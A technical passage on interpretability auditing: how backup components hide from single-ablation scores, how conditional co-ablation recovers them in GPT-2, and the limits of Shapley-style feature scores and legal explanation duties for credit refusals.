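An auditor's conclusion can depend on whether a later component is a counterweight or a backup, even when the usual measurements are identical. In both networks below, the first component contributes 4 to a margin of 2, and removing it lowers the margin to 1. Each sum lists the first component's output, the later component's output and the contribution of everything else, in that order.

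| Run | Later component is a counterweight | Later component is a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 4 − 3 + 1 = 2 | 4 + 0 − 2 = 2 |
| First component removed | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Later component removed | 4 + 0 + 1 = 5 | 4 + 0 − 2 = 2 |
| Both removed | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 0 − 2 = −2 |

With the counterweight, the small ablation effect is a fair measure of how much the first component mattered, because the counterweight was already cancelling most of its contribution and the rest of the network supports the decision without either of them. The contribution score of 4 is misleading in this case. With the backup, as with A and B, the decision depends on having at least one of the two components, so the small ablation effect is misleading.

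An auditor can often tell the cases apart by repeating McGrath and colleagues' comparison for a single decision, listing each later component's contribution before and after the ablation. A contribution that goes from −3 to 0 points to relaxed opposition, and one that goes from 0 to 3 points to a takeover. If no later contribution changes and the decision still stands, the remaining components were enough to produce it. Both kinds of change can occur in the same run, as they do in the names circuit, so the auditor has to classify each component separately.

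The unresolved dispute about heads with near-zero contributions matters less for auditing than for theory. Such a head may have been inactive, or its support for the decision may have cancelled its opposition to the first component. Either way, it writes 0 in the intact network and 3 after the first component is removed, and removing both the head and that component flips the decision.

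## Finding redundant components by removing them together

If an auditor suspects that two components back each other up, removing both takes only one run. Finding such a pair among a thousand other components is harder, because a backup may have a score of zero in every ranking the auditor has.

### Why a backup can look irrelevant

Add to the toy network a component N that always writes 0. In the ordinary run, N looks exactly like the backup B:

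| | B | N |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution score | 0 | 0 |
| Slope of the margin | 1 | 1 |
| Fall in the margin when removed alone | 0 | 0 |
| Further fall when removed after A | 2 | 0 |

Any score calculated from the first three rows gives B and N the same value. The last row separates them, but measuring it requires removing A first.

*Conditional Co-Ablation*, a July 2026 paper on self-repair, proves this with a backup that is active all the time but has no influence until it is needed. Let $q$ be 1 while the main component is present and 0 after its removal, let $b$ be the backup's output, and let $w$ be a change in the logits that favours the answer. The logits are

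$$z = z_{\text{rest}} + \big[\,q + (1-q)\,b\,\big]\,w.$$

In the ordinary run $q = 1$, so the bracket equals 1 whatever $b$ is. The slope with respect to $b$ is therefore 0, and removing the backup changes nothing. The same is true of an irrelevant component that has the same output but doesn't appear in the formula. Without the main component, $q = 0$ and the bracket equals $b$. Removing the backup then reduces the bracket to 0, while removing the irrelevant component still changes nothing.

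The proof covers only scores based on a component's output, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone. The network's weights, its attention patterns or the tendency of some heads to be active on the same prompts might still reveal a backup. Real backups also tend to have a small effect in the intact network.

### Interactions and the cost of testing sets

Let $e(T)$ be the fall in the margin when an experimenter removes all the components in a set $T$ in the same run. The interaction of two components is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects do not explain:

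$$I_{ab} = e(\{a,b\}) - e(\{a\}) - e(\{b\}).$$

For A and B, the interaction is $3 - 1 - 0 = 2$. For the two components of the saturated output, it is $1 - 0 - 0 = 1$. In the AND circuit, where removing either component already eliminates the whole output, it is $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$. Backups produce positive interactions because removing both components does more damage than the two separate removals combined. A negative interaction means that the damage from the two removals overlaps.

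Some researchers also use "redundancy" for the negative pattern, in which removing components together has less effect than the sum of removing each alone. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) removed groups of internal features from Geneformer, the gene-activity model discussed earlier. Removing pairs of features from the same biological pathway changed later features by an average of 0.74 times the sum of the single effects. For triples, the figure was about 0.59. If the two features in a pair are equally strong, removing either one alone does about two-thirds of the damage of removing both. The features may well carry overlapping information, but removing them one at a time would have detected both.

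Removing components in pairs can also miss redundancy. If any one of three components is enough to sustain the output, removing one or two has no effect, so every pairwise interaction is 0. Removing all three eliminates the output, an effect of 1. The three-way interaction is the joint effect minus the pair effects plus the single effects, which is also 1. Measuring it takes seven runs, one for each combination of removed components.

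A network with $n$ components has $2^n - 1$ non-empty sets of components that could be removed. For 1,024 attention heads, that is about $10^{308}$ sets, including about half a million pairs and 178 million triples. At a hundred runs a second, testing all the triples for a single decision would take about three weeks.

Testing a random sample of pairs may not help much either. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) measured interactions in a simulation of the neurons a fly uses to walk. All 24 randomly chosen pairs had an interaction of exactly zero, although another pair in the same circuit had an interaction of −0.89 on a scale where total failure is 1.

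### Conditional co-ablation

*Conditional Co-Ablation* avoids most of this cost by asking a narrower question. The analyst names a primary set $S$ that is already known to matter, and the method looks for components that matter more once $S$ is gone:

1. Run the intact network on a set of prompts and record the logits.
2. Remove each candidate alone and measure how much the logits change.
3. Remove the whole primary set and record the logits as a new reference.
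4. With the primary set still missing, remove each candidate and measure the further change.
5. Subtract the change in step 2 from the change in step 4, and rank the candidates by the result.

If $z_T$ is the vector of logits without the components in $T$, the score of candidate $u$ is

$$\text{growth}_u = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}}\big), \qquad \mathcal{E}(v) = \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2,$$

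averaged over the prompts. Here $p_i$ is the intact network's probability for token $i$, and $\bar v$ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. $\mathcal{E}$ is thus the variance of the logit changes, with likely tokens counting most. It is zero when every logit moves by the same amount, which would leave the probabilities unchanged. Because $\mathcal{E}$ looks at the whole output, the analyst does not have to name a rival answer.

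Removing a candidate $u$ after $S$ does extra damage equal to $e(S\cup\{u\}) - e(S)$. When both effects are written as sums of interactions, the terms without $u$ cancel, so the difference includes the candidate's interactions with every member of $S$, singly and in combination. The method does not identify which member of $S$ the candidate backs up, but it takes fewer passes over the prompts than testing each candidate with each primary head separately. For three primary heads and 141 candidates, it takes 283 passes beyond the intact one, compared with 567 for separate testing.

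#### Recovering the known backups

The test used the names circuit in GPT-2 small, with the three name mover heads as the primary set and the eight documented backup heads as the ones to find. It scored the ranking of heads by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for a random ranking.

| Score | Intact network | Without the name movers | Difference between the two |
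|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| AtP\* | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |
| Ablation, measured by $\mathcal{E}$ | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |

The best score from the intact network reached 0.665, while conditional co-ablation reached 0.941. Most of the gain comes from comparing the damaged network with the intact one, since gradient estimates do nearly as well as exact ablation when the intact score is subtracted from the damaged score. Testing the damaged network alone is less informative because it also gives high scores to heads that already mattered before the damage.

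Even with an AUC of 0.941, the top-ranked heads still need checking. Only four of the top eight were documented backups, and only six of the top twenty were. Some of the others may be undocumented backups. When the researchers removed the name movers and froze the top eight heads at their original outputs, so that these heads could not respond, the margin fell by a further 0.90. Freezing the eight documented backups instead lowered it by a further 0.57. But freezing heads chosen instead for being active on the same prompts as the name movers lowered it by 1.97, so a large drop does not show that the frozen heads are backups.

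In the more convincing controls, the researchers changed the primary set. They searched 5,000 random triples of heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and effect on the output. With each of these triples as the primary set, the AUC averaged 0.40, so finding the backups depends on removing the right heads, not just on doing equal damage to the network. In a separate control, holding normalisation at its original scale raised the AUC to 0.983, so rescaling did not produce the result.

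This test may be circular, because the documented labels came from an experiment that also removed the name movers. The researchers therefore built a second list of five likely backups, using only attention patterns, weights and contributions in the intact network. Conditional co-ablation found these with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

That second list also shows that activity in the intact network can help identify its backups. Ranking heads by how closely their activity follows that of the name movers gave an AUC of 0.93 on the documented labels, almost as good as conditional co-ablation. Part of that score comes from depth, since all eight backups are in the last three layers. Among heads in those layers, the AUC dropped to 0.776 for the activity ranking but only to 0.909 for conditional co-ablation.

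#### What joint removal adds

With zero ablation, the intact margin of 2.57 fell as follows:

| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 documented backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The effects within each group roughly add up, so an auditor who tested the groups separately would see no sign of redundancy. The interaction between the groups is $1.30 - 0.28 - 0.30 = 0.72$.

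Even so, about half of the margin remains after all eleven heads are removed, and the model still gets the right name in 71% of the sentences. The eleven heads together are therefore still not necessary for most individual decisions.

#### What the analyst has to supply

The method needs a primary set, and the paper treats finding one as a separate problem. An auditor could start with the components that have the highest contribution scores, such as A in the toy network. A short list is safer than a long one. With only one of the three name movers in the primary set, the AUC was still 0.94, but adding one unrelated head to the correct three lowered it to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. A wrong primary set still produces a ranked list, and nothing in that list shows that the set was wrong.

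In the saturated example, both components score zero, so the auditor has nothing to put in the primary set unless a denoising test finds one of them first. The auditor also needs prompts similar to the case under review. Sixteen prompts were enough for an AUC of 0.931, but the paper reports averages over prompts and does not test the method on an individual disputed decision.

Evidence from outside the names circuit is weaker. The researchers compared the growth scores with each head's share of the repair, for four kinds of primary head and three prompt formats each. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, they removed the four heads most responsible for continuing a repeated sequence, plus ten more that the method chose. In every model, this did more damage than removing the same four heads plus ten random ones, by a factor of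 6.7 on average. When AtP\* chose the ten heads using the intact network, the factor was 6.9. Removing any important head does damage, whether or not it is a backup, so this test cannot show that the method finds backups in those models.

### Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats

In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) reports a much larger gap between single and joint removal. Ye trained small transformers, each with four layers and 20 components, to reverse or sort lists of numbers, then tested them on longer lists than those used in training. Ye compared each component's gradient score with the fall in accuracy after ablation. The rank correlation, averaged over training runs with different random starts, was 0.72 for reversing but only 0.27 for sorting, and in one sorting run it was −0.18.

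Ye calls components that rank high by gradient but much lower by ablation Gradient Bloats, and calls the reverse Hidden Heroes. On the sorting task, removing one Bloat lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing all of a network's Bloats together lowered it by 43.8 points, about 14 times as much. Ye concludes that the Bloats compensate for one another and that gradients overrate them because they are redundant.

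The gradient score in this study, which differs from those described earlier, is the size of the gradient of the training loss with respect to a component's weights, adjusted for the number of weights. It measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in those weights, but it has no sign and doesn't take into account the component's output on a given input. People use such scores to decide which parts of a network to prune, so the comparison is useful, but this score's correlation of 0.27 is no evidence about attribution patching.

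The ratio of 14 is also misleading because it compares the joint drop with the average single drop, when it should use the sum of the single drops. By Ye's counts, there are about 3.5 Bloat heads per sorting network. Their single drops would add up to roughly 11 points, so the joint drop is about four times the sum. The networks also vary widely. In one, the average single drop was zero, but removing the heads together eliminated all 73 points of accuracy. In another, the average single drop was 9 points and the joint drop was 14, less than twice the average single drop.

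A joint drop in accuracy can be four times the sum of the separate drops even when the heads don't compensate for one another. If three heads each add 1 to a margin of 2.5 and none responds to the removal of the others, accuracy doesn't change until all three are removed, although their effects on the margin add up exactly. Ye counts a list as correct only if every number is right, which makes accuracy an even coarser measure.

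*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) gives a real example of redundancy in models that answer questions about pictures that conflict with what the models have learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing 21 heads together flipped many decisions, and 85.5% of those decisions did not flip when any one of the heads was removed alone. Removing single heads still lowered the margin by 0.2 to 1.7, so an auditor testing one head at a time would have found these heads by measuring margins but missed most of them by counting flips. In PaliGemma 3B, only 35.3% of the flips required removing more than one head, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

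On the sorting task, the names "Hero" and "Bloat" also seem the wrong way round. When Ye removed the top two components of each class, performance fell by 25.4 points for the Bloats and 13.9 for the Heroes, although the results varied widely between networks. Since the supposedly overrated Bloats mattered more as a group, their high gradient scores were arguably correct. The scores looked too high because Ye judged them by removing one component at a time. On the reversing task, removing the Heroes did do more damage, lowering performance by 36.4 points against 10.1 for the Bloats.

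### When exact single effects give no small set

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, October 2026) used a network small enough to test every connection exactly. The network, flyvis, has wiring based on a map of the fruit fly's visual system, and its developers trained it to estimate motion in video. It has 604 kinds of connection between cell types. Dhawan ranked them by the effect of removing each one, kept the highest-ranked and set the others to zero. A set of kept connections passed if the network still estimated roughly the right direction and amount of motion in at least six of eight clips.

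Across ten trained versions of the network, the ranking by exact effects needed a median of 320 connections to pass the test. Integrated gradients also needed 320, and attribution patching needed all 604. Better estimates of single effects would therefore not have brought the number below 320. The exact effects describe each connection with the rest of the network in place, but the test removes all but a few connections.

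Much smaller sets seemed to pass when Dhawan replaced each removed connection's signal with its average over the same clip, because those averages differed between clips and so still contained the answer. A search using these replacements found passing sets in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections, but only three of those sets contained any path from the fly's photoreceptors to the output.

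### Search strategies

Researchers can't test every set of components, so they have to choose which ones to try. The simplest search starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, undoing any removal that breaks the behaviour. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out what such searches guarantee. Repeating this search until every remaining component is indispensable can take on the order of $n^2$ tests for $n$ components, or about a million for 1,024 heads. A binary search needs only about ten tests, but it guarantees only that at least one component in the final set is indispensable.

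Even the longer search can stop too early. In an example from Hadad and colleagues, one component carries the right answer and two others carry identical signals that cancel. Removing only one of those two spoils the output because the other's signal is no longer cancelled, but removing both leaves the right answer intact. The search never tests removing two components at once, so it keeps all three when one would be enough.

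Mahdavi and colleagues instead start by removing everything they can. If the behaviour fails, they split the removed group and test each part, discarding any part the behaviour does not need. In the ideal case, finding $k$ necessary components among $n$ takes on the order of $k\log n$ tests. On the walking simulation, this method recovered a published circuit of 148 neurons exactly in three of seven attempts and found one of the same size in two more, within 97 tests each. The ideal case requires that removing more components never restores the behaviour, and they acknowledge that this does not hold in their simulation.

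A third approach is to remove every pair of components on a short list. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), which studied sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user), removed attention heads in pairs and identified three that can substitute for one another. Two of the three had already stood out when heads were removed one at a time. This approach works best for redundant components that are already active, because a dormant backup would not make the short list.

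### What a failed search can establish

Removing a large set of components can rule out many smaller sets at once. If removing more heads never restores a decision, and an auditor removes 20 heads together without changing the decision, then none of the roughly one million subsets of those heads is necessary. But removing more components can restore a decision. In the earlier example of two components that write +3 and −2, removing the first alone flips the decision, but removing both leaves it unchanged. Also testing each of the 20 heads individually would catch this case, but not every case like it.

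The result also covers only sets drawn from those 20 heads. Kendiukhov ran 13 ablation conditions on Geneformer's 324 heads, which have about $10^{97}$ subsets, and considered it unlikely that any subset holds a concentrated signal about gene regulation. Removing the 50 top-ranked heads caused little loss, which is fair evidence about sets within those 50, but a head outside the 50 could be a backup for one of them.

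How much a failed search can miss is clear from another of Dhawan's experiments. The new test was whether the fly model's motion-detecting cells kept their preferred directions. Starting from a core of 184 connections and adding one at a time, the search failed in all ten networks within 60 additions. A second search added whole cell types, each with all its outgoing connections, and succeeded in six. When Dhawan pruned those six solutions, only 13 to 31 added connections remained, well within the budget of the search that had failed. The first search had stalled because no single addition improved the score. (Four of the six cell-type solutions later failed a stricter check on the strength of the cells' responses.)

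Dhawan therefore does not treat the failed search as a lower limit on the size of a working set, and Mahdavi and colleagues label their smallest circuits "best-found". An auditor who finds no necessary set of postcode heads can report which sets the search removed, what replaced them and how far the margin fell, but cannot report that the decision was independent of postcode.

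## Feature scores and the reasons given for credit decisions

Lenders and their auditors usually score input features, such as income or account balance, because a list of attention heads is of little use to a refused loan applicant. Input features can also be redundant. People with high incomes tend to have high balances, so a model could rely on either and make nearly the same decisions, but the lender still has to choose which one to name in the refusal letter.

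### Shapley values for two correlated features

Most of these audits use Shapley values, which the SHAP software estimates. Imagine that the model starts out knowing nothing about an applicant and learns her features one at a time. Each new feature moves the output by some amount. A feature's Shapley value is the average of that amount over every order in which the features could arrive. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ features and $v(S)$ is the output when the model knows only the features in $S$, then feature $i$ gets

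$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

With two features there are only two orders, so each feature's value is the average of its effect when it comes first and when it comes second. The method therefore gives credit to both redundant features, which removing one feature at a time would miss.

$v(S)$ is difficult to compute because the model requires a number in every field. The software therefore fills the unknown fields with values from a set of background applicants and averages the outputs. The Shapley values then add up to the difference between this applicant's output and the average output for the background applicants. Integrated gradients also has this property, called completeness.

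Suppose income and balance, measured in standard deviations from the average applicant, have a correlation of 0.8, and one applicant has a value of −1 on both. Training might have produced a model that uses only income, one that uses only balance, or one that uses both. All three give her a score of −2 and reject her application.

The table compares two ways of filling in an applicant's unknown field. One draws a value from all the background applicants. The other draws only from those who resemble her in the known field, which gives conditional Shapley values. The conditional figures assume that someone at −1 on one feature averages −0.8 on the other.

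| Model | Income, balance (drawn from everyone) | Income, balance (conditional) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × income | −2, 0 | −1.2, −0.8 |
| 2 × balance | 0, −2 | −0.8, −1.2 |
| income + balance | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |

In the income-only model, the conditional method gives balance a score of −0.8 because a low balance is evidence of a low income. But she could double her balance without changing the output, so a letter that named balance would give her a reason the model never used. Drawing from everyone avoids this mistake, but it requires running the model on implausible people, such as someone with almost no income and a huge balance. The model's output for such people affects the scores, even though its training data may have included few of them.

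The choice of background applicants matters as well. For the third model, drawing from everyone gives each feature a score equal to the applicant's value minus the background average:

| Background applicants | Average income, balance | Her scores for income, balance |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| People in her occupation | −0.9, −0.3 | −0.1, −0.7 |
| People of her age | −0.3, −0.9 | −0.7, −0.1 |

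The model, the applicant and the refusal are the same in every row, but the main reason is first a tie, then her balance, then her income. None of these answers is wrong, because each explains why she scored lower than a different group of people. A list of Shapley values therefore means little unless the lender also says who was in the background data.

### Inferring a model's behaviour from its scores

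*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that even with a fixed background, scores of this kind can be uninformative about how the model responds to small changes in the applicant's features. The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including Shapley values and integrated gradients. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone.

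For a model that depends only on feature $j$, completeness and linearity leave just one possible score:

$$\phi_j = f(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\,[f(X_j)],$$

where $X_j$ is the feature's value for a random background applicant. The score depends on the output at the applicant's own value and the average output over the background. It does not depend on whether the output rises or falls around her.

Suppose a lender approves anyone with an output of at least 0.5, the applicant earns 30,000, and the background is a single person who earns 60,000. Two models give these outputs:

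| Income | 25,000 | 30,000 | 35,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Model Q | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Her income scores 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3 under both P and Q. A raise of 5,000 would get her approved by P but lower Q's output for her.

The general proof works the same way. Bilodeau and colleagues choose any behaviour they like near the applicant, then bend the model further away until the score takes any value they like. This requires two assumptions:

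- Some of the background lies outside the range of values that the auditor is asking about.
- The set of models that the auditor considers possible is rich enough to include any local behaviour of interest, combined with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Now let an auditor use the score to decide between two hypotheses, for instance that more income raises the output or that it lowers it. Sensitivity and specificity are the auditor's chances of being right when one or the other hypothesis is true, taking the least favourable model in each case. The theorem states that

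$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule based on the score can guarantee a better combination. The same limit applies to deciding whether the model responds to a feature at all, so a score of zero for postcode does not show that the model ignores it.

Attribution scores can also be unreliable for models that were not built to defeat auditors. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a family of simple one-variable curves with a random coefficient, the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight ordinary datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. Shapley values and integrated gradients were little better than guessing for predicting which direction of change would raise the output or whether the output was sensitive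 to the feature. Plain gradients sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method beat guessing by much on images.

The experiment on direction treated a high score as a sign that increasing the feature would increase the output. In a linear model, a feature's score is its weight times the applicant's value minus the background average, so an applicant with a below-average income gets a negative score even if more income would help her. The rule would fail for every such applicant, although dividing the score by that difference would give the right answer. Bilodeau and colleagues chose the rule because published work uses it, so their result is a fair warning about practice but weaker evidence about the scores themselves.

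The theorem does not cover several cases. In a linear model, the scores determine the weights. The gradient is reliable for small enough changes, although a raise of 5,000 may be too large. A lender can also rule out models like Q by training only models whose output never falls as income rises. This establishes the direction of the effect without any score, but not its size. For example, a model whose output stays at 0.4 from 25,000 to 35,000 and then climbs to 0.7 would also give her a score of −0.3, but the raise would not change its output.

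The theorem limits what an auditor can infer from the scores alone. The most useful way around this limit is to run the model. An auditor with access to it can enter 35,000 in the income field and read the output. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model repeatedly in this way once the auditor has a specific question.

### Rankings across equally good models

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by three independent researchers, prove a different result, about ranking features by their overall importance in a model. They define three properties:

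- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever that feature has the higher score in the model.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that training could produce.
- It is complete if it decides every pair of features, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with scores adding up.)

No feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if training can produce two models that order a pair of features in opposite ways. Suppose one model gives income a higher score than balance, and another gives balance the higher score. A complete ranking must put one of these features first, say income. A stable ranking must then put income first for both models, which makes it unfaithful to the second.

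Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, including salary and bonus, and trained 25 decision-tree models that differed only in their random seed. For 43.2% of the 6,602 applicants refused, the top reason depended on which model was used. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had at least one pair of correlated features whose order of importance changed in more than a tenth of the trained models.

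Two correlated features can switch order when a model is retrained only if they are also similarly important. In data on 32,581 real loans, the applicant's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order never changed because age was about three times as important. Caraker and colleagues state this condition correctly in one place, but elsewhere they write, contrary to their own loan data, that the only ways to prevent a switch are zero correlation, a training process that always produces the same model, or one with a built-in preference between features.

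#### One fixed model

An auditor who examines a single refusal needs to consider only the model that the lender ran. The ranking is automatically stable because it has to agree with only that model. Sorting the features by their scores gives a faithful ranking, which is also complete unless two scores are equal, so the theorem about faithful, stable and complete rankings does not rule it out. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does apply to a fixed model, because the many models it covers are those that the auditor cannot distinguish using the scores.

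Caraker and colleagues go too far when they call an audit for discrimination a coin flip. They imagine two auditors who examine models with the same design and training data but different random seeds, and who disagree about whether postcode matters more than income. The auditors may both be right, because they examined different models. If one model relies on postcode, the people refused credit by that model have grounds for complaint, even if training with another seed would have produced a model that doesn't.

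The proposed remedy can make a refusal letter less accurate. It averages each feature's scores over 25 or more retrained models and reports a tie when two features' averages are about equal. In one example, the letter would describe income and debt-to-income ratio as "jointly the primary risk factors", which would be false if the model that refused the applicant used income alone.

The theorem matters more when the claim covers more than one model. A lender that retrains every month cannot promise that next month's letters will give the same reasons for the same application. A validation report's feature ranking from one training run may not hold for the next. An applicant may also reasonably object that the decision was arbitrary if her refusal itself, and not only its explanation, depended on the random seed. Checking this requires comparing the retrained models' decisions, which can agree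 even when their feature rankings differ.

### The Bank of England staff comparison

In *Explainability in machine learning*, published in June 2026, Bank of England staff members Cickovic and Serafino tested how well common methods handle correlated features. The views in the paper are their own, not the Bank's. They generated two artificial datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, though mostly weakly, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise.

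They fitted four kinds of model to each dataset: linear regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network. To each model they applied four methods:

- SHAP.
- LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs around one case.
- Partial dependence plots, which show how the average output changes with one feature.
- Permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures the loss of accuracy.

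They then compared each method's ranking of the top ten features with the ranking by the true weights, and repeated this 500 times. The rank correlations were close to 1 when the features were independent. When the features were correlated, the medians typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs gave negative values. Features among the three most important sometimes dropped out of the top ten, and features with little or no weight took their places.

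Cickovic and Serafino conclude that these methods can obscure what drives a model's behaviour. Their comparison doesn't quite show that, because the true weights describe how the researchers generated the outcome, not what each model learned. If income alone determined the outcome but a model learned to use balance instead, a method that ranked balance first would count as a failure even though it described the model correctly.

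Linear regression can separate errors in the attribution method from errors in the model, because its fitted weights can be read directly. The method is wrong if its ranking disagrees with the fitted weights, and the model is wrong if those weights differ from the true ones. Until someone makes that comparison, the results are better evidence about using feature scores to learn what causes default than about using them to explain a credit refusal.

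They suggest sorting features into groups, such as credit behaviour or socioeconomic status, and reporting one score per group. This would work well in the example with income and balance, where the two scores add up to −2 for all three models under both methods of filling in unknown fields. But it would be a poor way to look for discrimination, because if a lender put postcode and income in the same group, the group's score could not show whether the model used postcode.

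### Legal duties to explain a refusal

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give specific principal reasons when they refuse an application. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued two circulars on how this applies to algorithms. Circular 2022-03 covered credit decisions based on complex algorithms, and Circular 2023-03 covered the proper use of the sample forms for refusal notices.

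The CFPB has since withdrawn both circulars. *Withdrawn Guidance*, a list on the bureau's website, dates their withdrawal to 12 May 2025 and still included them in June 2026. According to the NCLC (2025), a consumer-law centre, the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents that day, though the centre argues that lawyers can still use them in litigation. The withdrawal did not remove the duty to give reasons.

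American bank regulators also replaced their guidance on managing model risk. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a 17 April bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, announces new guidance issued jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The bulletin rescinds the main guidance, from 2011, and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. It still covers other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, a consultancy's summary. Those would include ordinary credit-scoring networks.

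The guidance concerns how banks develop, validate and monitor their models, and the OCC states that it sets no enforceable standards and that banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. A refused applicant gets no right to an explanation from it. (Caraker and colleagues, writing in May 2026, still present their averaged rankings as a way to satisfy the 2011 guidance, which the agencies had replaced a month earlier.)

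#### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling

European law gives applicants a more direct right. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union on 27 February 2025, began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and showed her a score that suggested very good credit standing.

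The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Its purpose is to let people contest the decision. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must still give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

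The judges also said that the Austrian court could accept an explanation that tells the woman how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Explainability*, infer that the Court had in mind an explanation of the individual case, from which she could learn what to change. That is a natural reading, but the Court said only that such an explanation could be enough and did not require it.

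A lender that sent only the averaged ranking that Caraker and colleagues recommend would have a hard time showing that it had explained the procedure "actually applied" to that applicant. An average over 25 retrained models describes what training tends to produce, and at least 24 of those models played no part in the decision.

#### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk AI system significantly affects them in a way they consider adverse to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Most systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness count as high-risk. Bauer and colleagues quote the article as requiring the organisation that used the system to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

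It is unclear when applicants can start relying on Article 86. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from most of those duties, so the postponement may not cover it. But the right applies only when a system is classed as high-risk, so a lender could argue that the right has no practical effect until the high-risk rules apply.

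### Contributing reasons and changes that would reverse a refusal

A feature can contribute to a refusal even if changing it alone would not get the applicant approved. Suppose income and balance can each be only high or low, and both are low for one applicant. A strict lender approves people only if both are high, and a lenient lender approves them if at least one is, so both lenders refuse her. In the table, approval is 1 and refusal is 0, and the Shapley values compare her with someone whose income and balance are both high.

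| | Strict lender | Lenient lender |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of income | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Shapley value of balance | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| If only her income were high | refused | approved |
| If only her balance were high | refused | approved |
| If both were high | approved | approved |

The Shapley values are identical, but she needs different advice for each lender. Raising either her income or her balance is enough for the lenient lender. The strict lender needs both, so she could spend a year raising her income and be refused again because of her balance.

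Regulation B's "principal reasons" seem to be contributions. If a reason had to be a single feature whose change would have reversed the refusal, the strict lender would have no reasons to give, since changing income or balance alone would not have been enough. That is an implausible reading of a rule that requires lenders to give reasons. If reasons are contributions, the strict lender should name both features, although the letter need not tell the applicant that fixing only one would not reverse the refusal.

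Article 86 also seems closer to contributions, because the "main elements" of a decision are what went into it, and the quoted text does not mention what would have happened with different data. The GDPR, as the Court interprets it, allows either kind of reason, provided the reason describes the procedure actually applied. But an explanation has to help the person contest the decision, and a list of scores gives little help if the same scores fit both the strict and the lenient lender.

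A statement about what would have reversed a refusal also needs to be specific enough to check. "A higher income would have helped" is too vague, but anyone with access to the model can test "an income of 35,000 with everything else unchanged would have led to approval" in one run. Changing only income may be unrealistic, because someone who earns more will probably also save more, so the lender might run the model again with both a higher income and a higher balance. For models with many features, several combinations of changes would usually reverse the refusal, and the lender has to choose which to report. Some, such as being ten years older, are useless to the applicant, though an auditor looking for age discrimination would want to see that one.

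## Attribution checked against ablation in medical and safety audits

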